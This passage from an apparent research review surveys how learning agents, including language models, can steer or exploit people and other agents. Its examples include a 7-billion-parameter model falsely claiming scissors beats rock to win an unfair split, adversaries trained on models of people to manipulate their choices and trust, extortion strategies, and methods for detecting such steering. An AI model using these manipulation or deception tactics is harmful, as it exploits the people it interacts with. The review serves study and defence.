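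They then froze its parameters and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, exploiting its tendency to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. A deployed AI model can therefore be steered within a single conversation or game even if its parameters never change.

When Weis and colleagues trained two such extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation. In their main experiment, agents that trained against both fixed strategies and other learning agents also learned to cooperate. These agents were naive learners within a game and shaped each other's behavior through slower parameter updates. When they trained only against other learning agents, or when the researchers told them what kind of partner they faced, they learned to defect.

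Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) worked with larger models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. In one of their games, two players exchange messages and then propose how to split some coins. Each player has a rock-paper-scissors hand that the other can't see, and the coins are worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand. The players do best overall if they report their hands honestly and the winner gets all the coins.

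A model with 7 billion parameters learned through ordinary reinforcement learning to exploit a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model run with little reasoning. The trained model sometimes claimed that scissors beats rock, and the larger model accepted an unfair split. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

Piche and colleagues also trained models with Advantage Alignment, froze them, and trained new agents to earn as much as possible against them. The new agents learned to cooperate because the frozen models responded to greed with greed. The frozen models therefore shaped what their partners learned without changing their own strategy. But they earned more than partners who cooperated unconditionally, averaging 134 to the partners' 103 or so in a similar game without messages.

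These experiments used older models. The largest model trained to shape a partner had 7 billion parameters, and larger models were used only as frozen targets, so the results don't show how well today's strongest models could do it.

### When shaping fails

LOLA can fail when its assumptions about its partner are wrong. Suppose an agent in the 4-or-6 game assumes that its partner's step size, η, is 0.1 and always demands 6. If the assumption is correct, a naive partner that starts by demanding 6 half the time will do so only 10% of the time after one update. If η is actually 0.001, the partner needs 42 updates before it demands 6 less than a third of the time, and until then the agent earns less than it would by conceding.

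The assumption that the partner is naive is also wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls their behavior "arrogant" because each tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. If both assume an η above 1/9 in the 4-or-6 game and start by demanding 6 half the time, both move to demanding 6 all the time. At that point, the first term of each agent's update is −4 but the second is above 4, so both keep demanding 6 and earn nothing. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) blends LOLA with a more cautious method to prevent such failures.

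In the prisoner's dilemma, two shapers can push each other into cooperation, which helps both, but in Chicken, each tries to make the other swerve, and they can crash. Lee and colleagues ran tournaments that show this difference. The table scales the scores so that the best method in each column gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and it omits some of the methods they tested. LOLA here had to infer its partner's policy.

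| Method | Prisoner's dilemma tournament | Chicken tournament | Chicken against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| LOLA | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

In Chicken, SHAPER and M-FOS went straight and DUOS did not yield to them, so these pairs mostly crashed. The naive learner outscored all four shaping methods. Lee and colleagues suggest that SHAPER and M-FOS did badly because they trained only against naive learners and so learned mainly to exploit. An agent trained this way could do well in a developer's own tests but badly once other companies deploy similar agents.

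Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test whether a trained ShapeLLM shaper could influence an unfamiliar partner. They tried partners with different starting behavior, but they trained a new shaper for each one and often changed the training settings. The players could choose only between two actions and could not talk. Small changes to the instructions also affected the results. With the payoffs in a table, the shaper's average score in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 3.96 to 3.50. When the two actions appeared in reverse order, one of the five Chicken runs ended with both players always swerving, because the shaper never tried going straight.

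Other methods can be hard to reproduce. Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out of their tournaments because their version did not match published results. In experiments by Piche and colleagues, two of eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a different language model, Olmo3, broke down and produced malformed text.

Shaping methods also need far more practice than one person can provide. ShapeLLM trained for 200 to 300 epochs, or 100,000 to 150,000 rounds if each epoch is one trial. A developer would therefore have to train the agent mostly on simulated people, using a learner model, which predicts a person's next choice from the choices and rewards so far.

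The agent can't read a person's parameters either, but it may be able to estimate what the person expects it to do. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) trains agents to influence a partner's beliefs by calculating how those beliefs would change over several steps. This can improve results in simple games, but in more complex games with hidden roles, the method is sensitive to how accurately the agent estimates future payoffs.

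## Experiments in which machines steered people

Most of the partners in the shaping experiments were software, which may learn quite differently from people. The most direct evidence about people comes from *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), which reports three experiments with 20 people each. All three used the same game, but the machine learned in a different way each time.

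### One game with several stable outcomes

Each person moved a cursor left or right, which set an action h between −1 and 1. The machine chose an action m, which the person could not see. The person saw only a bar whose height showed their current cost, and the instructions were to keep the bar as small as possible. The costs were:

Person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

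Machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

Lower is better for both. The table gives the main possible outcomes, with costs worked out from these formulas.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Machine commits to its best fixed action | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
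| Human-led outcome | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |

In the human-led outcome, the machine's best response is to copy the person (m = h), and the person picks the best action knowing this. With consistent conjectures, each side correctly predicts how the other reacts to small changes and acts on that prediction.

The person chooses an action, but the machine can choose a rule for reacting to it. The Nash equilibrium, the human-led outcome and the machine's optimum are then all stable, because for each one there is a machine rule under which neither party can do better by changing alone. This makes them much like rival conventions, and the experiments show how the machine's way of learning affects which one forms.

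### Faster reactions helped the person

In the first experiment, the machine followed its gradient, which means that it kept moving its action in the direction that lowered its own cost:

New m = m + α(h − m)

The adaptation rate α took seven values. At 0, the machine stayed at −0.2, its action in the Nash equilibrium, and at 1 it copied the person immediately. At the lowest rate above zero, 0.003, it would close half the gap to the person's position in about four seconds, assuming 60 updates a second. Each person played two 40-second trials at each rate.

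As the machine got faster, play shifted from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led outcome. At the slowest rate, people's actions differed significantly from the human-led outcome but not from the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest rate, the reverse was true. This shift lowers the person's cost by 44%, from 0.144 to 0.080, and leaves the machine's cost at 0.020.

People didn't need foresight to achieve this. When the machine copies them instantly, their cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2, so anyone who tries different positions and watches the bar will find that point. The result fits the theory that a slow party does well against a single fast partner.

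### Modeling the person backfired

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how the person reacted to it. It followed the rule m = Lh in one 20-second trial and added a small constant to m in the next. By comparing the person's typical position in the two trials, it estimated R, the change in h for each unit of change in m. It then switched to the slope that would be best if the person kept reacting in that way:

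New L = (1 − 2R)/(1 − R)

The machine began with L = 1. In theory, the person then moves 0.2 units in the opposite direction for each unit that the machine moves, so R is −0.2 and the new slope is about 1.17. The person's adaptation to the steeper rule changes R, so the machine's next estimate gives another slope. The process settles at a slope of about 1.35, where both sides have consistent conjectures.

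At that point the person's cost is 0.060, lower than in the human-led outcome, while the machine's cost has more than doubled to 0.043. Over ten rounds of estimation, Chasnov and colleagues found a significant shift toward this outcome in the slopes, but the shift in the actions was not significant.

The machine lost because it modeled how the person would respond to its actions but not how the person would adjust to each new rule it adopted. Its estimates of R did not differ significantly from what theory predicted, so bad estimates do not explain the loss. An agent can therefore lose by acting on good predictions of someone's next move if it treats that person's way of reacting as fixed.

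### Trial and error with response rules

The machine in the third experiment did not model the person. It used m = Lh in one trial and a slightly different slope in the next, compared its own cost in the two, and adjusted L in the direction that lowered the cost. Ten such pairs of trials took less than seven minutes.

When the machine follows m = Lh, the person's cost depends only on h:

(½ − L/3 + 7L²/30)h² + (2/15 − 22L/75)h + 12/125

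At L = 5/11 the middle term is zero, so the bar is shortest when h is 0, and m is then 0 as well. This point is the machine's optimum. If m stayed at 0, the person would do better to move a little to the left. But the machine then moves m to the left too, and because the person prefers m to be high, the person loses more from that than they gain by moving.

People's actions shifted significantly from the human-led outcome toward 0, and in the last trials the machine's cost was not significantly different from zero. The machine's slopes had not quite reached 5/11 (about 0.455), as expected after so few adjustments. Nine ideal adjustments would bring the slope to about 0.47, where the machine's cost is already close to zero.

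Chasnov and colleagues got the same result when they started the machine with a slope of 0 and when they moved its optimum to other nearby points. They also repeated all three experiments with differently shaped cost functions, and play again moved as the theory predicted.

The machine did better than its Stackelberg value, the cost of 0.016 that it would have had with its best fixed action. The earlier limits on what an optimizer can gain do not apply here, because they assume that the optimizer chooses each action without seeing the learner's current one. This machine saw the person's position and could choose its action based on it.

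Under this steering, the person's cost was 0.096, which is 20% higher than when the machine copied them but a third lower than in the Nash equilibrium. A machine that pursued only its own interest therefore left people better off than one that never reacted to them.

Like the trained shapers, the machine reacted to the person quickly, within a fraction of a second, but changed its rule slowly, only after each pair of trials. Once it had found the right slope, it could have stopped learning and people would still have ended up in the same place.

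### How close this comes to bargaining

Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing whether a fast agent can steer people toward its preferred convention. The machine had its own goals, influenced people only through its actions, and learned from each person in a few minutes. But several design features made steering easier than it would be in a negotiation.

People could not see the machine's actions, so they had little chance to notice that another party was profiting from their choices. They were also paid a fixed $2 whatever the bar did. People who realize a partner is exploiting them may accept a loss to resist, but in this experiment they had no visible partner to resist.

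The game was also smooth, in that a small change in the machine's rule lowered its payoff only slightly and produced a small change in the person's behavior, so a better rule could be found through small experiments. In the 4-or-6 game, demanding 6 slightly more often may not change the person's behavior at all until the person's threshold is crossed, and the agent gets nothing whenever both sides demand 6. An agent that learned only by small adjustments might stop demanding 6 too soon because it had not yet seen any benefit.

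Each experiment also had only 20 people, so finding no significant difference from a predicted value is weak evidence that people reached exactly that value. The evidence for the direction of the shifts is much stronger, particularly since the researchers reproduced the shifts in variations of the game.

### The effect of speed and of what people can see

Members of the same group tested adaptation speed again in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They ran three versions of the game with 30 people each, in which the person, the AI or both controlled two numbers instead of one. People saw their cost as the size of a circle. When the AI adapted faster, play again moved from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led outcome, and people's costs fell.

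The AI did best when it adapted at a moderate speed. In the version where both sides controlled two numbers, its cost would be about 0.9 at either equilibrium, according to the paper's formulas, but it was close to 0 when the adaptation rate was 0.01. At that rate, people settled about halfway between the two equilibria, where the researchers had placed the AI's optimum. Other games won't generally have this layout, but the result shows that a developer could sometimes steer people just by choosing how fast the AI reacts, without modeling how they learn.

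In a further experiment with 30 people, Isa and colleagues replaced the circle with a small heat map around the cursor that showed the cost of each nearby position if the AI kept its current action. The map gave more information than the circle and was accurate at each moment, but it moved people back toward the Nash equilibrium, the worse outcome for them. At the moderate speed, their costs also rose.

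The map left out the AI's reaction, so a nearby position could look better but turn out worse once the AI had adjusted. Isa and colleagues suggest that people rely more on such a map when they have trouble predicting what the AI will do. An assessor should examine the interface as well as the agent, because a display can influence the outcome even if every number on it is correct.

The researchers also simulated ways people might be learning. One simulated person tried a small move in each direction, let the AI respond to both, and moved toward the side with the lower cost. This reproduced the shift seen in the experiments. A person who followed the slope of their current cost, taking the AI's action as given, would end up at the Nash equilibrium at any speed.

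### The same kind of probing used to help

A machine can also vary its response rule to find out what a person wants. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), the person's action h and the machine's action m determine a shared cost, ½h² + ½m², that only the person can see. The machine has to find the best pair of actions by watching what the person does.

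The machine keeps estimates of the best h and the best m. In one trial, it holds its own action m at its estimate and records where the person settles, which gives a new estimate of h. In the other, it moves in step with the person. Suppose the best h and the best m are both 0, and the machine estimates h correctly but puts m at 0.4. It then follows m = h + 0.4, and the person's cost is lowest at h = −0.2, where m is 0.2. The machine adopts 0.2 as its new estimate of m. In theory, the remaining error halves with each repetition, so about a thousandth of it is left after ten.

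The method worked with 80 people in the one-dimensional game, starting from eight different wrong estimates. It also worked in three versions with more dimensions and 20 people each, and the results closely matched the simulations. Isa and colleagues envision devices such as exoskeletons that could reduce the effort of walking without measuring it. They point out that they told participants what to minimize, and that the method has not yet been shown to work when people have their own goals.

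The machine that steered people to its own optimum probed them in much the same way. An observer who sees an AI agent keep varying how it reacts to people can't tell which purpose this serves without knowing what the agent is set to minimize.

### An adversary trained on a model of people

None of these machines needed a learner model fitted to people's past choices. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used such a model to steer people in three tasks. Their method has three steps:

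1. Fit a small neural network with a memory to the choices of people who did the task under ordinary conditions.
2. Freeze this learner model and use reinforcement learning to train an adversary that steers it toward a chosen behavior.
3. Let the adversary loose on new people. The learner model now follows each person's actual choices, and the adversary uses the model's internal state to decide what the person will experience next.

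Because it trained on the model, the adversary could play hundreds of thousands of simulated rounds before it met anyone.

In the main task, people chose between two squares 100 times. After each choice, they saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary assigned a reward to one square, both or neither. Its objective was to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole task.

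The learner model was built from the choices of 484 people. When the adversary then played against 157 other people, they chose the target square in 70% of trials, although both squares had the same number of rewards available.

Simulations showed some of its tactics. It began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once the person favored that square, it rewarded the target only now and then, which was enough to keep them there, and placed the other square's rewards on trials where the person was unlikely to see them. If the person switched, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some people tended to try the other square once and go straight back, so it placed a reward on the other square just after they left it.

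The second task tested self-control. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The rare symbol appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and received no information about how the person was doing. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare symbols late in the task, when people were more likely to make errors.

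The third task is closest to strategic teaching. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could send some of them to a trustee. The amount sent was tripled, and the trustee then decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a learner model to 232 people who had played with a trustee that returned random shares, and trained two adversaries to play the trustee.

The selfish version aimed to earn as much as possible. In early rounds it sometimes returned up to 75% of what it received, even when the person had sent little. If someone sends 4 units, the trustee receives 12, and returning 75% means giving back 9. As people came to trust it, it returned less, and in the last round it returned nothing. This schedule resembles that of the employer who pays a bonus for half of the relationship and then stops, and both depend on knowing when the relationship will end.

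The fair version aimed to equalize total earnings. When a person sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning a third of this leaves both with 20. But when a person sends fewer than 5, the trustee earns less than the person even if it returns nothing. The fair version therefore repaid generously early on to encourage people to send more, and later repaid in proportion to what they sent.

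| Task | People behind the learner model | People tested | Result with the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target in 70% of trials |
| Self-control | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 in random order |
| Trust, selfish version | 232 | 209 | Trustee earned more than the random or fair trustee |
| Trust, fair version | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with the random or selfish trustee |

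Unlike a bargaining partner, the adversary in the first two tasks controlled the rewards or the order of events, and people could not affect its results by refusing to cooperate. These tasks resemble a recommendation system or a game with rewards more than a negotiation. In the trust task, people could protect themselves by sending less, but the selfish trustee still earned more.

### How well learner models predict people

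The adversary did somewhat worse against people than against its model of them. In the task with two squares, the model chose the target in 76.4% of trials and people chose it in 70%. Relative to an even split, the effect on people was about three quarters of what the model had predicted. The selfish and fair trustees also fell slightly short of their simulated results.

Dezfouli and colleagues mention that the people they tested may have differed from those whose data the model was fitted to. A more basic problem is that ordinary play includes few of the unusual situations an adversary creates, so the predictions of a learner model fitted to such play are least reliable where the adversary relies on them most. Dezfouli and colleagues propose refitting the model to the new data and repeating this until it works. A company that deals with the same customers every day could do this routinely.

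An adversary also needs a model that matches how its target learns. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard rule that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. It led Q-learners to the target in 73.4% of trials, but led the model of people there in only 58.1%. The adversary trained on people led Q-learners to the target in 55.2% of trials. People therefore don't learn like simple Q-learners, and a developer who assumed they did would lose most of the steering effect.

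More recent work suggests that the model can be very small. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML) describes behavior in the first two tasks with networks that have only four internal units. The paper's selection procedure selected this size in all 25 tests.

Machines can also estimate an individual's behavior quickly when the task has a clear structure. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a controller that estimates how much effort a person puts into following a moving target. In tests with ten participants, its main estimate leveled off within about 15 seconds after a person became active and dropped rapidly when they became passive.

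These are simple tasks in which people mostly respond to recent results. But in a division game, an agent must predict how long a person will hold out, which may depend on pride, a sense of fairness or what they think the agent is trying to do. People may also change their behavior once they know that a system is learning from it. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of policies that AI systems learn from human behavior, warns that neither the policies nor the training process is guaranteed to withstand participants who act strategically. A learner model's success in the two-square task is therefore weak evidence that an agent could time its demands correctly in a negotiation.

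### Whether people are no-regret learners

Much of the theory assumes a no-regret learner, but the experiments by Chasnov and colleagues suggest that people can benefit from departing from this assumption. In the human-led outcome, the person's action h and the machine's action m are both 0.2. If m stayed there, the person could lower their cost from 0.080 to 0.044 by moving to h = −0.067. Someone who stays at h = 0.2 therefore has a regret of about 0.036 at every moment, which does not shrink with time.

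The person is still right to stay, because the machine would follow if they moved. External regret doesn't account for this reaction, but the repeated policy regret proposed by Liu and colleagues does. In the Nash equilibrium, the person has no regret and a cost of 0.144. The heat map showed people what they could gain if the AI stood still, which encouraged them to make the same assumption that external regret is based on, and many then did worse.

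The task with two squares shows the opposite case, in which having no regret doesn't protect the learner. Suppose a learner sees the rewards on both squares and always picks the one with more rewards so far. The adversary can place the target's 25 rewards on the first 25 trials and the other square's 25 on the last 25. The target is still ahead by 25 to 24 before the final trial, so the learner picks it every time, apart from a possible wrong guess on the first trial. It earns 25, the same as it would have earned by always picking either square, so it has neither external regret nor swap regret. It could have earned 50 by switching squares after trial 25.

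Studies also show that people adapt to programmed opponents. In *Strategic adaptation of humans playing computer algorithms in a repeated constant-sum game*, participants played 100 rounds against each of three programs designed to detect patterns in their play. They changed both how often they chose each action and how their choices depended on recent rounds. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* reports that people can learn to exploit a predictable program, but some patterns are much harder for them than others, and an advantage typically takes tens of rounds to appear.

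None of these experiments measured people's regret directly, so they don't establish how closely people follow any of the learning rules in the theory. Bidding data that look like no-regret learning, such as Bing's, come from advertisers who have a lot of data and often use software. For an individual, an assessor should treat the theoretical limits as rough guidance and calculate regret from that person's record if one is available.

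### Detecting steering from behavioral logs

George and colleagues propose a way to detect steering without access to the system doing the steering. An auditor fits a small network to the record of a user's choices and rewards, then calculates the preference the network would converge to if the user kept choosing the same option without reward. The auditor flags the case if that preference lies outside the range found among people in ordinary conditions.

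In the task with two options, this preference rose from −0.24 log-odds in ordinary play to +1.11 under an adversary, which corresponds to a rise from about 44% to 75% in the probability of choosing the option. People steered by an adversary tended to stay with an option even when it had stopped giving rewards.

George and colleagues also report that people's preferences before the steering began predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36% of people resisted, and they had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start. If this result holds up, a company could use initial preferences to identify the people who are easiest to steer, and a regulator could use them to decide whom to protect.

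The correlation may be less informative than it looks. The reported slope is −0.86, so susceptibility falls by 0.86 for each one-unit increase in initial preference. If susceptibility is the change in preference from start to finish, the slope would be −1 even if people's final preferences were unrelated to their initial ones, because those who start lower have further to rise. A better test would be whether initial preference predicts how often new people choose the target.

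The audit can also raise false alarms. A user's preferences may drift because one option has become better, or because the user has changed for reasons unrelated to the system. The auditor therefore needs a comparison group that faced similar rewards without an adversary. Such a group may be hard to find when nearly everyone uses the same few platforms.

Only the operator has a record of the rewards people missed, but an auditor who can obtain it has a more direct check. In the task with two squares, the adversary steered people toward a target square by placing the other square's rewards on trials when it expected them to choose the target. If the rewards had been placed without regard to a person's behavior, someone who chose the target in 70% of trials would miss about 70% of the rewards on the other square. If many users missed far more than that, it would suggest that the system was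 predicting their choices and hiding rewards from them.

Neither check would catch an agent that steers by commitment, such as one that always demands 6, because it hides nothing and the person learns normally. Detecting such an agent still requires testing it against a simulated partner who refuses to give in.

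## How people resist steering and steer machines in return

Some people refuse to give in even when giving in would earn them more, but most of the theory assumes that people gradually move toward whatever earns them the most. Experiments with extortion strategies test this assumption well, because a person always earns more by cooperating against an extortioner.

### What an extortion strategy enforces

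The experiments mostly use a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can force the two average payoffs onto a straight line, whatever the other player does. For an extortioner, Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, give the relation as:

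Extortioner's payoff − 1 = χ · (partner's payoff − 1)

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. If χ is 3, the extortioner gains three points over mutual defection for every point its partner gains.

The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. One strategy with a χ of 3 never cooperates after its partner has defected. After its partner has cooperated, it cooperates with probability 9/13 if it also cooperated in that round and 7/13 if it defected. Against a partner who always cooperates, it cooperates in an average of 7 out of 11 rounds, so its average payoff per round is 3.73 and its partner's is 1.91.

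The relation fixes how the two sides share the gains from cooperation, but the partner determines how large those gains are. If the partner always defects, both sides earn 1. The extortioner therefore profits only if its partner adapts by cooperating more, and two extortioners playing each other earn 1 each.

### People cooperated less with extortioners

In their 2014 experiment, Hilbe and colleagues had 60 students in Germany each play 60 rounds against one of four programs. The instructions did not say whether the opponent was a person or a computer. Two programs were extortionate, with a χ of 3 or 1.5. The other two were generous: they enforced a similar relation, but measured from the 3-point payoff for mutual cooperation. The stronger generous program always falls short of 3 points by three times as much as its partner does.

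The next table shows the long-run averages these rules imply for the stronger program of each kind, with the program's payoff first.

| Program | Person always defects | Person always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 1, 1 | 3.73, 1.91 |
| Generous | 0.69, 2.23 | 3, 3 |

A person who switches from constant defection to constant cooperation gains 0.91 per round against the extortioner and 0.77 against the generous program. So someone who cared only about their own earnings would have at least as much reason to cooperate with the extortioner as with the generous program.

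People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and in 67.7% against the generous ones. The stronger extortioner averaged 1.92 points, and the people facing it averaged about 1.28. The stronger generous program averaged 2.37 points, and its partners averaged about 2.80. The extortioners therefore outscored their partners but earned less than the generous programs. The stronger extortioner got only a third of what it could have gained above the payoff from mutual defection.

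Even after practice, people cooperated less with the extortioners than with the generous programs. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortioners rose from 30% to 40%, which was not a significant change, and a third of the people playing against them never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

Hilbe and colleagues interpret the withheld cooperation as costly punishment, in which someone gives up part of their own payoff to reduce another party's. A person who cooperated 10% less lost about 0.11 points per round, while the stronger extortioner lost about 0.29, or 2.6 times as much. More than half of the participants said a wish for equality had affected their decisions. Reciprocity may also explain part of the result. People cooperated 81% of the time after their partner had cooperated and 22% of the time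 after a defection, so they would cooperate less with a program that defects more even if they had no wish to punish it.

Refusing can also benefit a person if the extortioner can adapt. Chen and Fu identify "unbending" strategies, including generous ones, against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. If a person follows the rule of the stronger generous program, an extortioner with a χ of 3 averages 2.5 and the person 1.5. With a χ of 2, the extortioner averages 2.6, and as χ approaches 1, both averages approach 3. Until the extortioner adapts, the person earns about 0.4 less per round than they would by always cooperating, but an extortioner that learns will find that it earns the most from an equal split. As in the 4-or-6 game, the outcome depends on which side adapts.

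### When extortion succeeded

The people in the 2014 experiment may have thought they were playing against another person, and 60 rounds may have been too few to learn from. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) varied both conditions in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. They had 256 students play against the stronger extortionate or generous program for 60 or 500 rounds, and told half of them that the opponent was a computer.

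When people knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program earned more than the generous one, averaging 2.94 per round compared with 2.26. People's cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, that program averaged 3.13, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. When people knew they were playing a computer but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. When people did not know, the generous program earned more in both the 60-round and 500-round games.

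Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect less fairness from a machine and so take less offense. If so, rules that require companies to disclose when a customer is dealing with an AI could weaken the resistance that protects people from unfair terms, at least in long relationships.

People have also extorted one another successfully. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) offered a €10 bonus for earning at least 10% more than one's partner over 49 rounds. The bonus was more than the average player earned in the game. When only one player in each pair could win the bonus, 10 of 18 did. Their partners often defected in response, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. Without the bonus, extortion would not have been profitable, and in games with no bonus many players were generous. A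 developer who scores an agent by whether it beats its partner, rather than by how much it earns, creates a similar incentive.

Power over partners had an even clearer effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) had a central player play separate games with two others. In one version, the central player could replace either of them every ten rounds with a third person, who until then earned nothing. Of the 29 central players with this power, 13 became extortioners, compared with 1 of 17 without it. The extortioners averaged 2.71 points per game and their partners 1.61, while in the other groups with replacement both sides averaged 2.21. The players chose whether to extort, so some of the difference in points may come from having compliant partners.

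Extortion can also succeed when it is part of a Nash equilibrium. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a game in which one player does best to cooperate whenever the other's chance of cooperating is above 25%. The other player can exploit this by cooperating only part of the time. People met a new partner in every round. When partners could see how often a player had cooperated, 10 of 29 players earned more than mutual cooperation would have paid. In a version where players set their strategies in advance, 17 of 29 did. When partners saw only the player's last action, nobody earned more than that in either version.

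The full record helps the extortioner because partners can tell someone who cooperates 75% of the time from someone who never does, so they can accept the first and refuse the second. If they see only the last action, a defection by either looks the same. A company whose AI agent has a public record of somewhat unfair but predictable terms might benefit in the same way.

Refusal can achieve less in these cases than in the 2014 experiment. Refusing puts pressure on an extortioner if it lowers the extortioner's earnings enough to change its behavior. The bonus more than made up for that loss, and when extortioners could replace their partners, much of the loss fell on the person who refused. With a visible record, partners could refuse terms that were worse than usual, but they still earned more by accepting the usual terms than by refusing them.

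### People exploit learning programs

People also try to influence how machines behave. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) had 681 people, most of them online, play a 40-round duopoly game against one of five learning programs. Participants knew they faced a computer but not which learning rule it used. Each firm chose an output, the price was 109 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. In the Nash equilibrium, both firms produce 36 units and earn 1,296 per round. A Stackelberg leader, which commits to its output first, produces 54 and earns 1,458, while its follower produces 27 and earns 729.

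People earned substantially more than every program except one that imitated. They often did so by producing so much that the program cut its own output. Against a program that played its best response to the previous round, 19% of first-time players and 32% of repeat players produced at least 50 units in nearly every round.

Players could beat the program and still earn less than the 1,296 they would have earned in equilibrium. First-time players averaged slightly less than that against the best-response program and two others. Repeat players averaged more than that against the best-response program and against one that responded to the person's whole record.

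One person earned even more than the leader's profit by repeating a cycle of four outputs. The table leaves out the small random errors in the program's choices.

| Person's output | Program's output | Person's profit | Program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 | −33 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 | 1,053 |

In the first round of the cycle, the person floods the market. The program responds by producing nothing, and the person then makes high profits for three rounds while the program's output recovers. The person's profit averages 1,520 per round over the cycle. Schipper, one of the experimenters, later worked out the best possible strategy, which earns only 2 more per round. The person can exceed the leader's profit here because a program that best-responds only to the last round is not a no-regret learner.

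The imitating program copied the output of whichever firm had earned more in the previous round. Both firms sell at the same price, so the one that produces more earns more as long as the price exceeds the cost. If a person raises output to 54, the program copies this, the price falls to 1 and neither firm makes a profit. People earned less than half as much against this program as against the three programs just described, and less than the program did.

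A program that imitates would also be hard to steer in the 4-or-6 game. If a person demands 6 while the program demands 4, the program switches to 6. If the person stays at 6, both earn nothing, and because neither has done better than the other, the program keeps demanding 6. It also keeps demanding 6 if the person concedes, so a very simple program can hold out as firmly as one that plans to.

People also played more aggressively against computers than against one another. In a similar experiment between people, average output was 9% below the equilibrium level. Against computers, it was 33% above that level, or 17% above for people who played for money in a laboratory. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may care less about fairness toward a computer or expect it to be easier to fool. The programs were much simpler than current AI agents, so the experiment is better evidence that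 people try to steer machines than that they would succeed against an agent that models them.

### People who know that an AI is learning from them

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects, with both getting nothing after a rejection. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people responded to 24 proposals for dividing $10, half from an AI and half from other people. About half of the participants learned at the start that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group accepted offers of $4 to $6 about as often as the other participants but rejected more offers of $1 to $3.

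Rejecting more unfair offers while training an AI looks like strategic teaching, but later results suggest a less calculated motive. In a second experiment, people also rejected more unfair offers when only others would face the AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found that people who had trained an AI kept up the new behavior in a later session without training. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had people train an AI that would respond to offers. People still rejected unfair offers, even though accepting low ones would have earned them more immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later.

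Participants in the first experiment received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $2 offer cost them less than half a cent on average. The effect may be smaller when rejecting an offer costs more. Still, it suggests that a learner model fitted to ordinary play could underestimate how much people resist.

Results from the ultimatum game also roughly suggest which conventions people would resist. Responders tend to reject offers below 30% of the total, and the smaller share is 40% in the 4-or-6 game and 20% in the 2-or-8 game. A person who holds out against an agent that demands 6 gives up 4, while the agent loses 6, or 1.5 times as much. If the agent demands 8, the person gives up only 2 and the agent loses four times as much. If people can see the split, an agent can probably steer them more easily toward accepting 4 against its 6 than 2 against its 8.

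### Steering people with arguments

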